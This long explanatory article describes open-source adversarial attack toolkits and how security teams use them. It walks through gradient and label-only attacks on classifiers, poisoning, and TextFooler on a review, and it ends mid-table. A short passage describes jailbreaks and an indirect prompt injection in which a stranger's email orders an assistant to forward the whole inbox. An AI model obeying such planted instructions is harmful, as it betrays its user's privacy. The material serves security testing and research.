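# Open-source adversarial attack toolkits and their use by security teams

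## What attack toolkits are and where they came from

An adversarial attack toolkit is a free software package that runs known attacks against a machine-learning model and records which ones work. The user names a target (the model or application under attack) and chooses the attacks. The package then builds the hostile inputs, sends them and collects the responses. Researchers wrote the best-known early toolkits from 2016 to 2018, mainly to fool image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. Several later toolkits, made for security staff and software developers, attack chatbots and other applications that run on large language models.

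An *attack library* provides attacks that a programmer runs from code, usually against a classifier. A *scanner* sends its built-in attacks to a language model and reports which ones succeeded.

### The attacks and how people measure them

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. For example, a small change to the image of a stop sign can make a vision system read it as a speed-limit sign. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions this as one of several well-known cases.

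The *perturbation budget*, written ε, is the largest change that the attack may make. For a classifier C and an image x, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

C(x + δ) ≠ C(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, call this an untargeted attack, because any wrong answer will do. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit". Researchers measure size in several ways, and a common one is the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.03 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to 3% of the full range, or about 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A budget of 0.3 allows ten times as much. A larger ε makes a wrong answer likelier but also makes the tampering easier for a person to notice, as Papernot, Faghri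 and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, point out. A robustness figure without its ε therefore means very little.

The attacker's access to the model matters as much as the changes the attacker may make. With *white-box* access, the attacker can see the model's internals, including its architecture and learned parameters, and use them to calculate which pixels to alter. With *black-box* access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, like anyone who uses a model through a website. A company can test a classifier it trained itself either way, but it usually has only black-box access to a model it rents from a supplier.

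Language models brought other attacks. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a model that declines to write malicious software may write it when the user presents the request as a scene in a novel. A *prompt injection* consists of instructions that override those of the application. The user may type them directly, or they may be in content that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, in which case the injection is *indirect*. For example, a stranger could email someone whose assistant summarises their mail and include an order to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The assistant might obey when its owner asks for a summary. No developer would train a model to refuse to forward mail, which is an ordinary task; it is harmful here because the order came from a stranger. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues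 (2024) accordingly argue in *garak* that an attack on a language model presupposes some explicit knowledge of what the application's builder intended. Image classifiers rarely raise this difficulty, since a stop sign has the same correct label whoever deploys the model.

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. If an attack changes the label of 150 out of 200 images, its rate is 75%. The rate is less settled for a language model, because the same prompt can fail on one try and work on the next. Microsoft (2024) named this as one of the main differences between testing generative AI and testing ordinary software. If a prompt works 5% of the time, an attacker who sends it 20 times has about a 64% chance of at least one success, assuming the tries are independent. A reported success rate therefore needs to include both the goal and the number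 of tries.

### Benchmarks, scans and assessments

The same attacks serve three activities that differ in who carries them out and in what they produce.

Researchers run *robustness benchmarks*, in which they fix a dataset, a set of attacks and a budget to get a score that others can compare with their own. Papernot and colleagues give a sample sentence for reporting a result, which includes the library version, the attack, an ε of 0.3 and the resulting accuracy, 97.9% in their illustration. Some benchmarks feed a public ranking, such as RobustBench, a leaderboard for image classifiers cited in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026). The score measures only the model under the stated conditions, not any application that uses it.

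In a *vulnerability scan*, a developer or security operations team points the tool at one particular target, and the tool runs its stock of attacks against it. The scan produces a list of weaknesses and the inputs that exposed them. Derczynski and colleagues compare garak with Nmap, a long-established program that identifies the machines and services on a network by sending packets and reading the replies. When Microsoft announced its toolkit Counterfit in 2021, it advised organisations to repeat such scans to measure progress against a baseline. Somebody still has to read the list and decide which weaknesses matter to the business that runs the system.

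A company's own security staff or outside testers make that judgement in a *security assessment*, a planned test of a system with a scope, findings and a report. They often use *red teaming*, which means testing a system by acting as its attacker, by hand or with tools. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, recommends choosing attacks according to what the system can do and where people will use it. Tools help testers cover more ground, but Microsoft also held that they often need to probe by hand to find blind spots. The findings can decide whether a product ships. NVIDIA, the chip company that backs garak, postpones the release of a language model that falls short in red teaming.

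A bank that plans to put a chatbot on its website could encounter a benchmark, a scanner and an assessment. The supplier of the underlying model publishes a benchmark score for resistance to jailbreaks. One of the bank's engineers runs a scanner against the chatbot overnight and finds that it answers forbidden questions written in an unusual encoding. An assessment team then asks whether a customer could use the chatbot to see someone else's balance. To answer that, the team has to examine the chatbot's access to account records and the checks between the two, which neither the score nor the scan covers.

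NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* explains that a developer can train a model on a public benchmark's fixed prompts, or patch it against them, so a perfect score does not show that the model is secure. A low score does still show that it has weaknesses. Likewise, a scan that finds nothing does not show that a model is secure, because the scanner tries only the attacks in its collection or those it can generate.

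### Why researchers wanted shared code

The toolkits began with a problem in benchmarking. In the mid-2010s, a researcher who proposed a defence for image classifiers often had to program the attacks as well. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) complained in *Foolbox* that the code for most known attacks was either unavailable or worked with only one deep-learning framework, and that two implementations of the same attack often differed in many details. This made published results hard to interpret. If a paper reported that a defended model kept 90% of its accuracy under attack, readers could not tell from that figure whether the defence had worked or the attack code had taken too few steps or contained a bug.

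Papernot and colleagues first described the CleverHans library in 2016. They justified it by arguing that benchmarks are not comparable without a standard implementation of the attack, because a good result may come from a robust model or may "merely indicate a weak implementation".

Rauber and colleagues define a model's robustness as the average, over many inputs, of the smallest change that makes the model go wrong. In practice, nobody can be certain of finding that smallest change, so an attack searches for a small one, and whatever it finds is at least as large as the true minimum. A poor search can therefore only make the model look more robust than it is. Their remedy is to run as many attacks as possible and keep, for each input, the smallest successful change that any of them found. This is feasible only when many attacks share one interface, which Foolbox and CleverHans provided.

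CleverHans is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) compared the horse to models that give the right answer for the wrong reason. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) lists CleverHans beside AdversariaLib, a library from the University of Cagliari for testing classifiers under attack. The makers of CleverHans treated it mainly as a measuring tool. If a bug fix changed a benchmark figure, they counted it as a breaking change and raised the major version number, so that nobody would compare figures from before and after. CleverHans was also meant to supply developers with examples for adversarial training, which mixes adversarial examples into a model's training data to make the model more resistant to attack.

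Some early claims for CleverHans went too far. Goodfellow told potential users that if they benchmarked with the library, they could be sure their models were "robust to the best known attacks". Shared code removes the differences between laboratories' versions of an attack, but it cannot guarantee that the collected attacks suit a new defence or that the user has configured them well.

Language researchers met the same problem a few years later. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) called re-implementing earlier work "time-consuming and error-prone", and they wanted their package to do for language processing what CleverHans had done for images. According to Derczynski and colleagues, many published attacks on large language models were research code that needed significant modification before it would run in a general setting. AI red teams could use ART for image systems,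 but for language models they depended on whatever code researchers had released with their papers. The purpose of toolkits had also widened by then, as Derczynski and colleagues wanted people without expertise in the field to be able to check a model quickly for specific weaknesses.

Microsoft's Counterfit started as a collection of scripts, each written to attack an individual model, and grew into a general tool for attacking many systems. PyRIT began similarly in 2022, as one-off scripts that the company's red team used on generative AI. Red teams need to avoid rewriting their attacks for every new product, but they have little need to reproduce figures from journals.

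### The main toolkits

The table gives the year of each toolkit's first public release or of the paper that introduced it. Work on some toolkits started earlier. Owotogbe and colleagues date the first code in ART's public repository to 2017 and in TextAttack's to 2019, and the scripts that became PyRIT go back to 2022.

| Toolkit | Year | Maker | Kind of target | Intended user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
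| CleverHans | 2016 | Researchers at Pennsylvania State University, Google Brain and elsewhere | Image classifiers | Researchers and machine-learning developers |
| Foolbox | 2017 | University of Tübingen | Image classifiers | Researchers |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | 2018 | IBM; a Linux Foundation project since 2020 | Classifiers of images, text and tabular data | Researchers and developers |
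| TextAttack | 2020 | University of Virginia | Text classifiers and other language-processing models | Researchers |
| Counterfit | 2021 | Microsoft | Models that take text, images or other data | Security professionals |
| garak | 2023 | Leon Derczynski and colleagues; backed by NVIDIA | Language models and dialogue systems | Penetration testers and security operations teams |
| Promptfoo | 2023 | Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo; now part of OpenAI | Applications built on language models | Application developers |
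| PyRIT | 2024 | Microsoft | Generative AI systems that handle text, images or audio | Red teamers and machine-learning engineers |

Promptfoo's first open-source release, in 2023, was a tool for comparing prompts and models, and red teaming was added later (D'Angelo, *Celebrating 100,000 Users*). The founders set up the company in 2024 (Webster and D'Angelo, *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*). In March, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring the firm and would continue the open-source project. A developer of leading language models thus owns one of the main free tools for attacking applications built on them.

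Both the makers and the intended users of the toolkits changed over the years. Universities produced 22 of the 28 robustness tools that Owotogbe and colleagues catalogued, a list that includes the first five toolkits in the table. Companies made the language-model toolkits or back them. CleverHans and Foolbox served people who wanted a numerical result for a paper. Counterfit's makers borrowed the workflows and vocabulary of Metasploit, a popular program for breaking into computer systems, so that security testers would find their tool familiar. In *Promptfoo Raises $5M to Fix Vulnerabilities in AI Applications*, Webster wrote of designing the first version "for people like me — application developers".

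However, security teams may not use a tool that was built for them. Did these packages make attacks on models a routine part of security assessment? Which attacks did they make easy, and which parts of real systems did they leave untested?

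## How libraries attack image classifiers

With CleverHans, Foolbox or ART, a programmer can attack an image classifier in about ten lines of code. The programmer connects the model to the library, declares the range of valid pixel values, chooses an attack and a limit on how much each image may change, runs the attack, and counts the images that the model now gets wrong. The library does the harder work of calculating whether to raise or lower each pixel value.

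### Using the gradient against the model

A classifier learns by reducing its *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its answer is. A common choice, which Nicolae and colleagues use in their description of ART, is

L(x, y) = −log F_y(x),

where F_y(x) is the probability that the model gives to label y for the image x. If the right label gets a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it gets only 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss. An attacker with white-box access leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to raise it.

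The *gradient* of the loss, written ∇ₓL, lets an attack do this with little computation. For each pixel value, it gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Frameworks for building neural networks, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, already compute gradients for training, so an attack can use the same code.

The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, uses the gradient once:

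x_adv = clip(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), x_min, x_max).

The sign function replaces each number in the gradient with +1 or −1, according to its sign. Every pixel value therefore moves by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The clip function then sets any value outside the valid range to the nearest limit. In an untargeted attack, y is the label the model currently gives the image. In a targeted attack, y is the label the attacker wants, and a minus sign replaces the plus so that the loss for that label falls.

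A model with three features is small enough to attack by hand. Suppose it computes the score

s(x) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 0.2

and answers "A" if the score is positive and "B" if it is negative. For the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), the score is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the answer is A. To raise the loss for A, an attacker has to lower the score, which means lowering x₁ and x₃ and raising x₂. If each feature moves by ε, the score falls by 2ε + 3ε + ε = 6ε. A change of 0.6/6 = 0.1 per feature brings the score to exactly zero, and anything larger flips the answer. With a budget of 0.12, FGSM produces the input (0.38, 0.32, 0.28), whose score is −0.12, and the model answers B.

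The score falls by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and that sum grows with the number of features. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each had a weight of 0.01 in a linear model, an ε of 0.03 could move the score by about 45. Changes too small for a person to notice can therefore add up to a wrong answer.

Deep networks are not linear, so their gradient changes as the image changes, and the direction that FGSM computes at the start may be wrong by the end of a large step. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many small steps and computes a new gradient at each one:

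x_{k+1} = Π(x_k + α · sign(∇ₓL(x_k, y))).

α is the size of one step. The projection Π limits the total change to each pixel value to between −ε and +ε, then clips the result to the valid range. On the three-feature model, with α = 0.05 and ε = 0.12, the first two steps lower the score to 0.3 and then to 0. The third would bring the total change to each feature to 0.15, so the projection cuts it to 0.12, and the score ends at −0.12. PGD gives the same result as FGSM here because a linear model's gradient is the same everywhere. On a deep network, the gradient can change between steps, and PGD usually finds misclassified inputs that FGSM misses.

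PGD computes one gradient per step, so a run of 40 steps takes about 40 times as much computation as FGSM. Nicolae and colleagues note that FGSM's speed makes it popular for adversarial training, which needs many examples. PGD often starts from a random point within the budget, so that repeated runs follow different paths. ART treats an older attack, the Basic Iterative Method, as PGD without the random start.

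### Running the attack in each library

A sample script for Foolbox on GitHub attacks ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, with 16 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled dataset. The script wraps the PyTorch model and specifies that pixel values run from 0 to 1. It then measures the model's accuracy on the unaltered photographs as a baseline, because any that the model already misclassifies shouldn't count as successes for the attack. Next it runs projected gradient descent (PGD) with 13 different limits, from 0 to 1, on how much the attack can change the pixels.

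Foolbox returns two versions of the altered images, from before and after it enforces the budget, and a table showing whether the attack succeeded on each image at each budget. The share of images on which the attack failed is the *robust accuracy*. At a budget of 0, this should equal the ordinary accuracy. At a budget of 1, the attack can turn any photograph into any other, so if the robust accuracy is still high, the attack is probably broken. With only 16 photographs, each one accounts for more than six percentage points, so the script can demonstrate the software but uses too few images for a benchmark.

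In ART, the user creates a classifier object from the model, its loss function, the input shape, the number of classes and the valid range of pixel values. The user creates an attack object from that classifier and a limit on how much each image may change, then calls its "generate" method on a batch of images. The method returns altered images of the same shape, which the user runs through the classifier to count how many predicted labels changed. A sample ART notebook on nbviewer follows this order with a less common attack, which alters one image until a chosen layer of the network responds to it as it would to a different image. The notebook sets a limit of 35/255 per pixel value, a step size of 1/255 and a maximum of 100 steps.

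CleverHans has the thinnest interface. Since version 4, each framework has its own folder of attacks, and the user calls an attack as an ordinary function, passing it the model, the images, the budget and the valid range. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, reproduces tutorials from the library's documentation. In these, the user trains small models on handwritten digits or tiny photographs and then attacks them with FGSM and PGD.

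#### What the wrapper hides

PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX store images and compute gradients differently. Rauber and colleagues designed Foolbox's wrapper to give every attack the same methods for getting predictions and gradients, so that one implementation of an attack can work with every framework.

The wrapper also handles preprocessing, since most image networks need normalised inputs. In the Foolbox script, it subtracts 0.485 from each red value and divides by 0.229. The attacker changes the picture before this happens, so the library has to trace the gradient back through the normalisation to the original pixels. ART does the same for defences that alter the input, such as compression, and approximates the gradient when such a defence has none. Without that step, an attack would test only the model and not the defence its owner meant to evaluate.

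Foolbox can combine the predictions of one model with the gradients of another. This lets a tester attack a model that has no usable gradient by using gradients from a similar model to create adversarial examples that may also fool the target. ART has a wrapper that averages predictions and gradients over random transformations of the image. An attack that succeeds on average over many transformations is more likely to work when the image is photographed than one tuned to a single digital file.

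#### What the user must still get right

A wrapper cannot verify that the user has described the model correctly. If a user normalises the photographs before passing them to the library and doesn't declare this, a budget of 0.03 applies to the normalised values. For the red channel, that is only 0.03 × 0.229 ≈ 0.007 on the original scale. The attack can then change a pixel by less than 2 of the 255 brightness steps, rather than the 8 or so the user expects, so the model looks more robust than it is. Version 3.3.3 of Foolbox added a check that inputs lie within the declared range, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native*. The check catches some of these mistakes, but not when the user also declares a wider range to fit the normalised values.

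Foolbox's sample script passes the correct labels to the attack. Nicolae and colleagues advise against doing this in ART's untargeted attacks because the perturbation may then reveal the correct label, and a model trained on such examples can learn to read the label from the pattern of the changes. By default, ART uses the model's own prediction instead.

The user also chooses the test images, the number of steps and the definition of success, any of which can change the result. Rauber and colleagues therefore ask anyone who publishes a Foolbox result to state the library version, input samples, attacks, any non-default settings, success criterion and distance measure.

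### Fixed budgets and smallest changes

FGSM and PGD, as the formulas present them, test whether an attacker can fool a model by changing each pixel by at most a fixed amount, ε. Rauber and colleagues built the original Foolbox to find the smallest change that would fool the model. Even its version of FGSM needed no ε from the user. It computed the gradient once and then searched for the shortest step in that direction that changed the label.

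The two approaches produce different kinds of result. Suppose that the smallest successful changes for three images are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.2. A test with a fixed budget of 0.1 gives a robust accuracy of one in three. A search for the smallest changes gives all three distances, which are enough to calculate the accuracy at any other budget but can't be recovered from the accuracy at one budget. The distances average 0.09, but a single image that is very hard to attack can raise the average and hide how easily the others fail.

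ART can also search for the approximate minimum budget that FGSM needs. The user sets an increment and a maximum, and the library raises the budget by that increment until the label changes or the budget reaches the maximum. On the three-feature model, a search with increments of 0.03 would fail at 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09 and succeed at 0.12, so it would return 0.12 although the true minimum is 0.1. A smaller increment narrows this gap but takes more attempts.

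Other attacks search for the smallest change directly. The Carlini and Wagner attack, which ART includes, looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′).

The first term is the squared size of the change. The second, ℓ(x′), is zero once the model gives the wrong answer by the margin the attacker chose, and positive until then. The constant c sets the weight of a wrong answer relative to a small change. If c is too low, the search barely changes the image and the attack fails, and if it is too high, the attack succeeds with a larger change than it needed. ART therefore solves the problem repeatedly, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. DeepFool, available in both Foolbox and ART, is faster. It treats the network as linear near the current image, computes the distance to the closest boundary between labels, steps there and repeats.

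"Smallest" also depends on how the attacker measures size. On the three-feature model, an attacker who changes every feature by the same amount must change each by at least 0.1. In straight-line distance, the nearest point on the boundary is 0.6/√14 ≈ 0.16 away, and reaching it takes a change of about 0.13 to the second feature and less to the others. An attacker who can change only one feature can raise the second by 0.2. All three changes bring the score to zero, but they suit different attackers. For example, the first suits one who can tint a whole picture faintly, and the last suits one who can put a small mark on it. ART has a separate attack, the Jacobian Saliency Map Attack, for limiting the number of pixel values that change.

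Foolbox has since moved towards fixed budgets as well. In version 3, the user can pass a list of budgets, as the sample script does. An attack that seeks the smallest change needs only one run to produce results for every budget, whereas PGD has to run again for each one. A security tester who already knows how much tampering would go unnoticed needs only one budget. Finding the smallest change is more useful to a researcher comparing two models with no particular attacker in mind.

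### Attacking a model that returns only a label

A company that rents an image-moderation service cannot compute the model's gradient. If the service reports probabilities, an attacker can estimate the gradient by changing a pixel value slightly and measuring how the probability changes. Doing this one value at a time would take at least 150,528 queries per gradient for a 224-by-224 colour image, but ART includes a wrapper that estimates the gradient from fewer predictions. If the service returns only "allowed" or "blocked", most small changes to the image don't change the result.

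They do have a visible effect at the boundary between two labels, where the slightest change can turn one answer into the other. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2020, depends on this. ART includes the attack, and Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Foolbox Native*, count it among the attacks for which their library provides the reference implementation. An untargeted run works as follows:

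1. Find any image that the model labels differently from the original. The attack can add random noise until the label changes, or start from a picture of something else.
2. Test the image halfway between this one and the original, and keep whichever half of the line contains the change of label. Each query halves the gap, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of its first length. The result is an image that the model only just gets wrong.
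3. Add many small random nudges to that image, one at a time, and query the model on each. Average the nudges, with a plus sign for those that kept the wrong label and a minus sign for those that restored the right one.
4. Move the image in the direction of that average, which points roughly away from the right label. If the model labels the new image correctly, halve the step and try again.
5. Search back towards the original, as in step 2, and repeat from step 3. The image usually ends each round closer to the original than it began.

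Step 3 takes the place of the gradient. In symbols, for B random nudges u₁ to u_B of size δ, the attack estimates the direction as

v = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b,

where φ is +1 for a wrong label and −1 for the right one. Each query contributes one bit of information, so the estimate is rough unless B is large.

The three-feature model shows how quickly this can work when the estimate is good. Suppose the attacker sees only the label "A" or "B", with no scores, weights or gradients, and starts from (1, 1, 1), which the model labels B. A search along the line from there to the original finds the boundary at (0.875, 0.8, 0.85), where the largest change to any feature is 0.6. The attacker learns from the random nudges that lowering x₁ and x₃ and raising x₂ leads further into B. A step of 0.6 in those directions, clipped to the valid range, gives (0.275, 1, 0.25). The line from that point back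 to the original crosses the boundary at (0.455, 0.36, 0.37), where the largest change is 0.16. A second round, with a step of 0.11, reduces the largest change to about 0.13, and further rounds approach the true minimum of 0.1.

Real images need far more queries, nearly all of them in step 3. Suppose the attack uses 100 nudges in the first round and increases the number with the square root of the round, because the estimate must be more precise as the image gets closer to the original. Ten rounds then take about 2,200 queries and 50 rounds take about 24,000, plus a dozen or so per round for the searches along the line. At ten queries a second, 50 rounds take 40 minutes for one image and about four weeks for a thousand. At one dollar per thousand queries, each image costs $24. An attacker who needs only one image to get through may find that cheap, and can stop as soon as the change is small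 enough, but a tester who wants a robustness figure for a whole dataset may not be able to afford it. The supplier may also notice thousands of nearly identical pictures from one account.

Attacks that need the extra queries are not necessarily worse. Rauber and colleagues reported in 2017 that the Boundary Attack, an earlier label-only method from the same laboratory, changed images as little as the best gradient-based attacks did.

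### ART's wider design

Foolbox and CleverHans concentrate on adversarial examples. ART covers four kinds of attack, which IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* lists as evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference:

- *Evasion* changes the input so that a finished model gets it wrong. FGSM, PGD and HopSkipJump all belong here, as do all 17 attacks in the 2018 paper's list.
- *Poisoning* changes the training data. For example, an attacker who adds a small yellow square to some training pictures of stop signs, and labels them "speed limit", may get a model that reads signs correctly until someone attaches a yellow square to one.
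- *Extraction* copies a model by sending it many queries and training a second model on the answers.
- *Inference* reveals private facts about the training data, such as whether a particular patient's record was in it.

A security team may care more about the last two than about altered pictures, particularly if its model was trained on medical records or was expensive to train. According to the notes in GitHub's *Releases*, version 1.14 of the library added poisoning attacks on object detectors and measures of privacy risk, and version 1.17 added a way to test whether a record was in the training data without knowing its true label.

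#### Estimators

ART connects attacks to models through wrapper classes, now called *estimators*. Each class provides the methods that its kind of model can support. The basic class in the 2018 design provides predictions, which are enough for black-box attacks. A second class adds gradients for white-box attacks, another gives access to the layers of a neural network, and another exposes the structure of decision trees. An attack can run against any estimator that has the methods it needs. For example, HopSkipJump can run on a decision tree because it needs only predictions, but PGD cannot because it needs gradients.

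ART's most general wrapper takes any Python function that returns predictions. A tester can write a function that sends an image to a remote service and converts the reply into the format ART expects, and ART's black-box attacks will then run against that service. This helps security teams, who often have to test a system without its source code. Microsoft's Counterfit later used ART for some of its attacks.

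Other estimators cover object detectors, which locate and name the things in a picture, and models that predict a number. Version 1.16 added an estimator for models from Hugging Face, a large public repository.

#### Models that read tables

Banks and insurers make many automated decisions from tables of figures rather than images. IBM Research said it extended ART to conventional models and tabular data partly because company data often takes that form. The library supports scikit-learn, a popular collection of conventional methods, and XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, which combine many decision trees. One of its attacks works directly on decision trees. It uses the tree's rules to find a nearby branch with a different answer, then changes the features that those rules test so that the input reaches that branch.

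A perturbation budget suits tabular data less well than images. All pixels share one scale, and a small change to any of them is equally hard to see. A loan application may contain income, age and number of previous defaults, and a budget of 0.1 on a common scale means something different for each. The applicant can exaggerate their income but cannot change a default that the bank has on file. If the second feature of the worked example were the record of defaults, an attacker could change only the features with weights 2 and 1, and the smallest change that flips the classification would double to 0.6/3 = 0.2. An attack that ignores this limit would find a weakness that no applicant could exploit. The tester has to work out which features an attacker controls, because the model file does not contain that information.

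#### Defences and measurements

ART also supplies defences, so a developer can attack a model, protect it and attack it again with the same software. Some defences change the training, the best known being adversarial training, while another adds random noise to the training images. Others process the input before it reaches the model, for example by compressing it as a JPEG or reducing the number of colours, to try to remove small perturbations. The library also has detectors that flag suspicious inputs, and a filter for poisoned data that groups training examples by the activity they cause inside the network and looks for anomalous groups.

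Users can attach several input defences to a classifier, and ART applies them in order whenever an attack queries it, so each attack tests the model and its defences together. ART also computes robustness measures, such as the average size of the smallest input change that fools the model. For groups of decision trees, it includes a verification method that, unlike an attack, can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the model's answer to a given input.

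### Scope and maintenance

The table compares the three libraries as they stood in the most recent records for each.

| | CleverHans | Foolbox | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of attack | Evasion | Evasion | Evasion, poisoning, extraction, inference |
| Defences | A few | None | Many, for training, inputs and detection |
| Models | Neural networks in PyTorch, TensorFlow 2 or JAX | Neural networks in PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX | Neural networks, decision trees and other conventional models, object detectors, any prediction function |
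| Latest release | 4.0.0, July 2021 | 3.3.4, March 2024 | 1.20.1, July 2025 |
| Last recorded repository update | April 2024 | December 2025 | December 2025 |

The libraries also differ in speed. Rauber and colleagues rewrote Foolbox for version 3 so that attacks run directly in PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX and process many images at once. The original Foolbox was slower because it converted data to a common format. In 2020, they argued that ART, a competitor, had inherited the same weakness from Foolbox's design. They also wrote that CleverHans had traditionally supported only TensorFlow, but version 4 supports all three frameworks and drops TensorFlow 1, according to the project's GitHub release page.

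CleverHans has had no release since version 4.0.0, which Snyk, a company that tracks the security of software packages, dates to 24 July 2021. Snyk rates the project's maintenance as inactive. The repository was last updated on 10 April 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, whose later records show no commits (saved changes to the code) over a full year. Goodfellow and Papernot, who together made about half of the project's 2,476 commits, have since handed over its maintenance to a laboratory at the University of Toronto. The documentation still contains a promise of "continual development", but the newest version of PyTorch listed there for testing is 1.7, from 2020. CleverHans remains useful for reproducing older papers and for reading a plain implementation of an attack, but a team that wants to test a current model would first have to check that the library still runs with the team's software.

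Foolbox is in better condition, though its releases have also stopped for now. PyUp dates version 3.3.4 to 4 March 2024, and the package page that Rauber and colleagues maintain lists no newer release. Ecosyste.ms records a repository update on 3 December 2025, so someone was still working on the code 21 months later. Users who install the published package do not get the later changes.

ART is the most actively maintained of the three. Version 1.20.1 was released on 7 July 2025, according to the download tracker pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, and OpenTrain, which follows the code behind research papers, lists a repository update on 12 December 2025. The previous release, 1.20.0, added support for recent versions of YOLO, a family of object detectors, and dropped two outdated frameworks (NewReleases, *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0*). Anyone who needs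 to repeat an experiment in one of those frameworks has to install an older version of ART.

releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists a vulnerability in ART with a severity of 9.8 out of 10, affecting every version through 1.20.1. The flaw is in a component for Kubeflow, a system that runs machine-learning jobs on clusters of computers. When this component loads a model file for a robustness test, it also loads any Python objects hidden in the file, which can run an attacker's code. Teams that test models from outside suppliers are the most exposed because they open files they have no reason to trust. Until a fixed version appears, they can avoid the Kubeflow component or load such files only on an isolated machine.

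## How TextAttack attacks text classifiers

An attacker can raise a pixel value in an image by a hundredth, but can't change a word by such a small amount. A text classifier first turns each word into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and an attacker with white-box access can compute how the loss changes with those numbers. But slightly changing the embedding of "good" usually produces numbers that match no word, so the attacker has to replace whole words. There are far too many combinations to try them all. If each word in a 20-word review had 50 possible replacements, there would be about 10³⁴ versions of the review.

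The limit on pixel changes used in image attacks, ε, doesn't work for text. People rarely notice a change of 0.01 in every pixel value, but they can always see that two texts differ, and one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Deleting "not" from "I would not recommend this film" turns a negative review into a positive one, so a classifier that then labels it positive is correct. A text attack therefore needs rules about which edits leave the correct label unchanged, and TextAttack uses these rules in place of ε.

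### Four interchangeable parts

Morris and colleagues noticed that published text attacks had many parts in common, so they built TextAttack from four kinds of component:

- The *goal function* checks the model's output to decide whether the attack has succeeded. It also scores failed attempts, so that the attack can tell which came closest.
- The *transformation* proposes edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym or deleting a letter.
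- The *constraints* reject edits that change the text too much, for example in meaning or grammar.
- The *search method* decides which edits to try and in what order.

An attack on a model F and a text x looks for an altered text x′ such that

G(F, x′) is true, and C₁(x, x′), …, Cₙ(x, x′) are all true,

where G is the goal function and C₁ to Cₙ are the constraints. The table breaks six published attacks into these parts.

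| Attack | Goal | Transformation | Main constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Any wrong label | Swap a word for a near-synonym | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, most important words first |
| Genetic attack | Any wrong label | Swap a word for a near-synonym | Word similarity, share of words changed, fluency | Genetic algorithm |
| BAE | Any wrong label | Swap in a word that a language model predicts for the gap | Part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, most important words first |
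| DeepWordBug | Any wrong label, or a chosen one | Insert, delete, swap or replace letters | Number of letters changed | Greedy, most important words first |
| HotFlip | Any wrong label | Swap in the word that the gradient favours | Word similarity, part of speech, at most two words | Keeps the ten best partial edits at each step |
| Seq2Sick | A translation with no word in common with the original translation | Swap a word for a near-synonym | Number of letters changed | Greedy, most important words first |

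HotFlip uses gradients to rank the possible swaps, which requires white-box access to the model. The other five attacks need only the model's outputs.

A TextAttack *recipe* combines four parts, including a goal function, and runs with a single command. Morris and colleagues described 16 recipes in their 2020 paper and now list 21 on the package's page. To try the TextFooler recipe on a translation system, a researcher only needs to replace the goal function. Microsoft later reused TextAttack's attacks in Counterfit.

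### TextFooler on one review

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler as an attack on models that return a score for each label but reveal nothing else. Suppose that a sentiment classifier gives a positive score of 0.96 to this review:

"A charming film with a clever script and two lead actors who clearly enjoy working together."

The scores and candidate words in this example are illustrative.

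The attack first ranks the words by importance. It deletes one word at a time, queries the model on what remains, and records how far the score for the original label falls:

I(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without w).

Without "charming", the score is 0.72, so the word's importance is 0.24. Without "clever", the score is 0.81, so that word's importance is 0.15. No other deletion lowers the score by more than 0.07. The attack has now made 17 queries, one for the original review and one for each of its 16 words. It does not replace common function words such as "a" and "with", because doing so would make the review ungrammatical.

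Next, the attack collects up to 50 nearest neighbours of "charming" from a set of embeddings that places synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. TextAttack's recipe requires a similarity of at least 0.5 between the two words, where 1 means identical. The replacement must also be the same part of speech, except that nouns and verbs can replace each other. Finally, a separate model compares the 15 words around the change before and after the swap, and the recipe rejects the swap if their similarity is below 0.84. The recipe skips this last check for texts shorter than 15 words, so short messages have less protection against a change of meaning.

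| Word | Candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| charming | charms | Fails the part-of-speech check |
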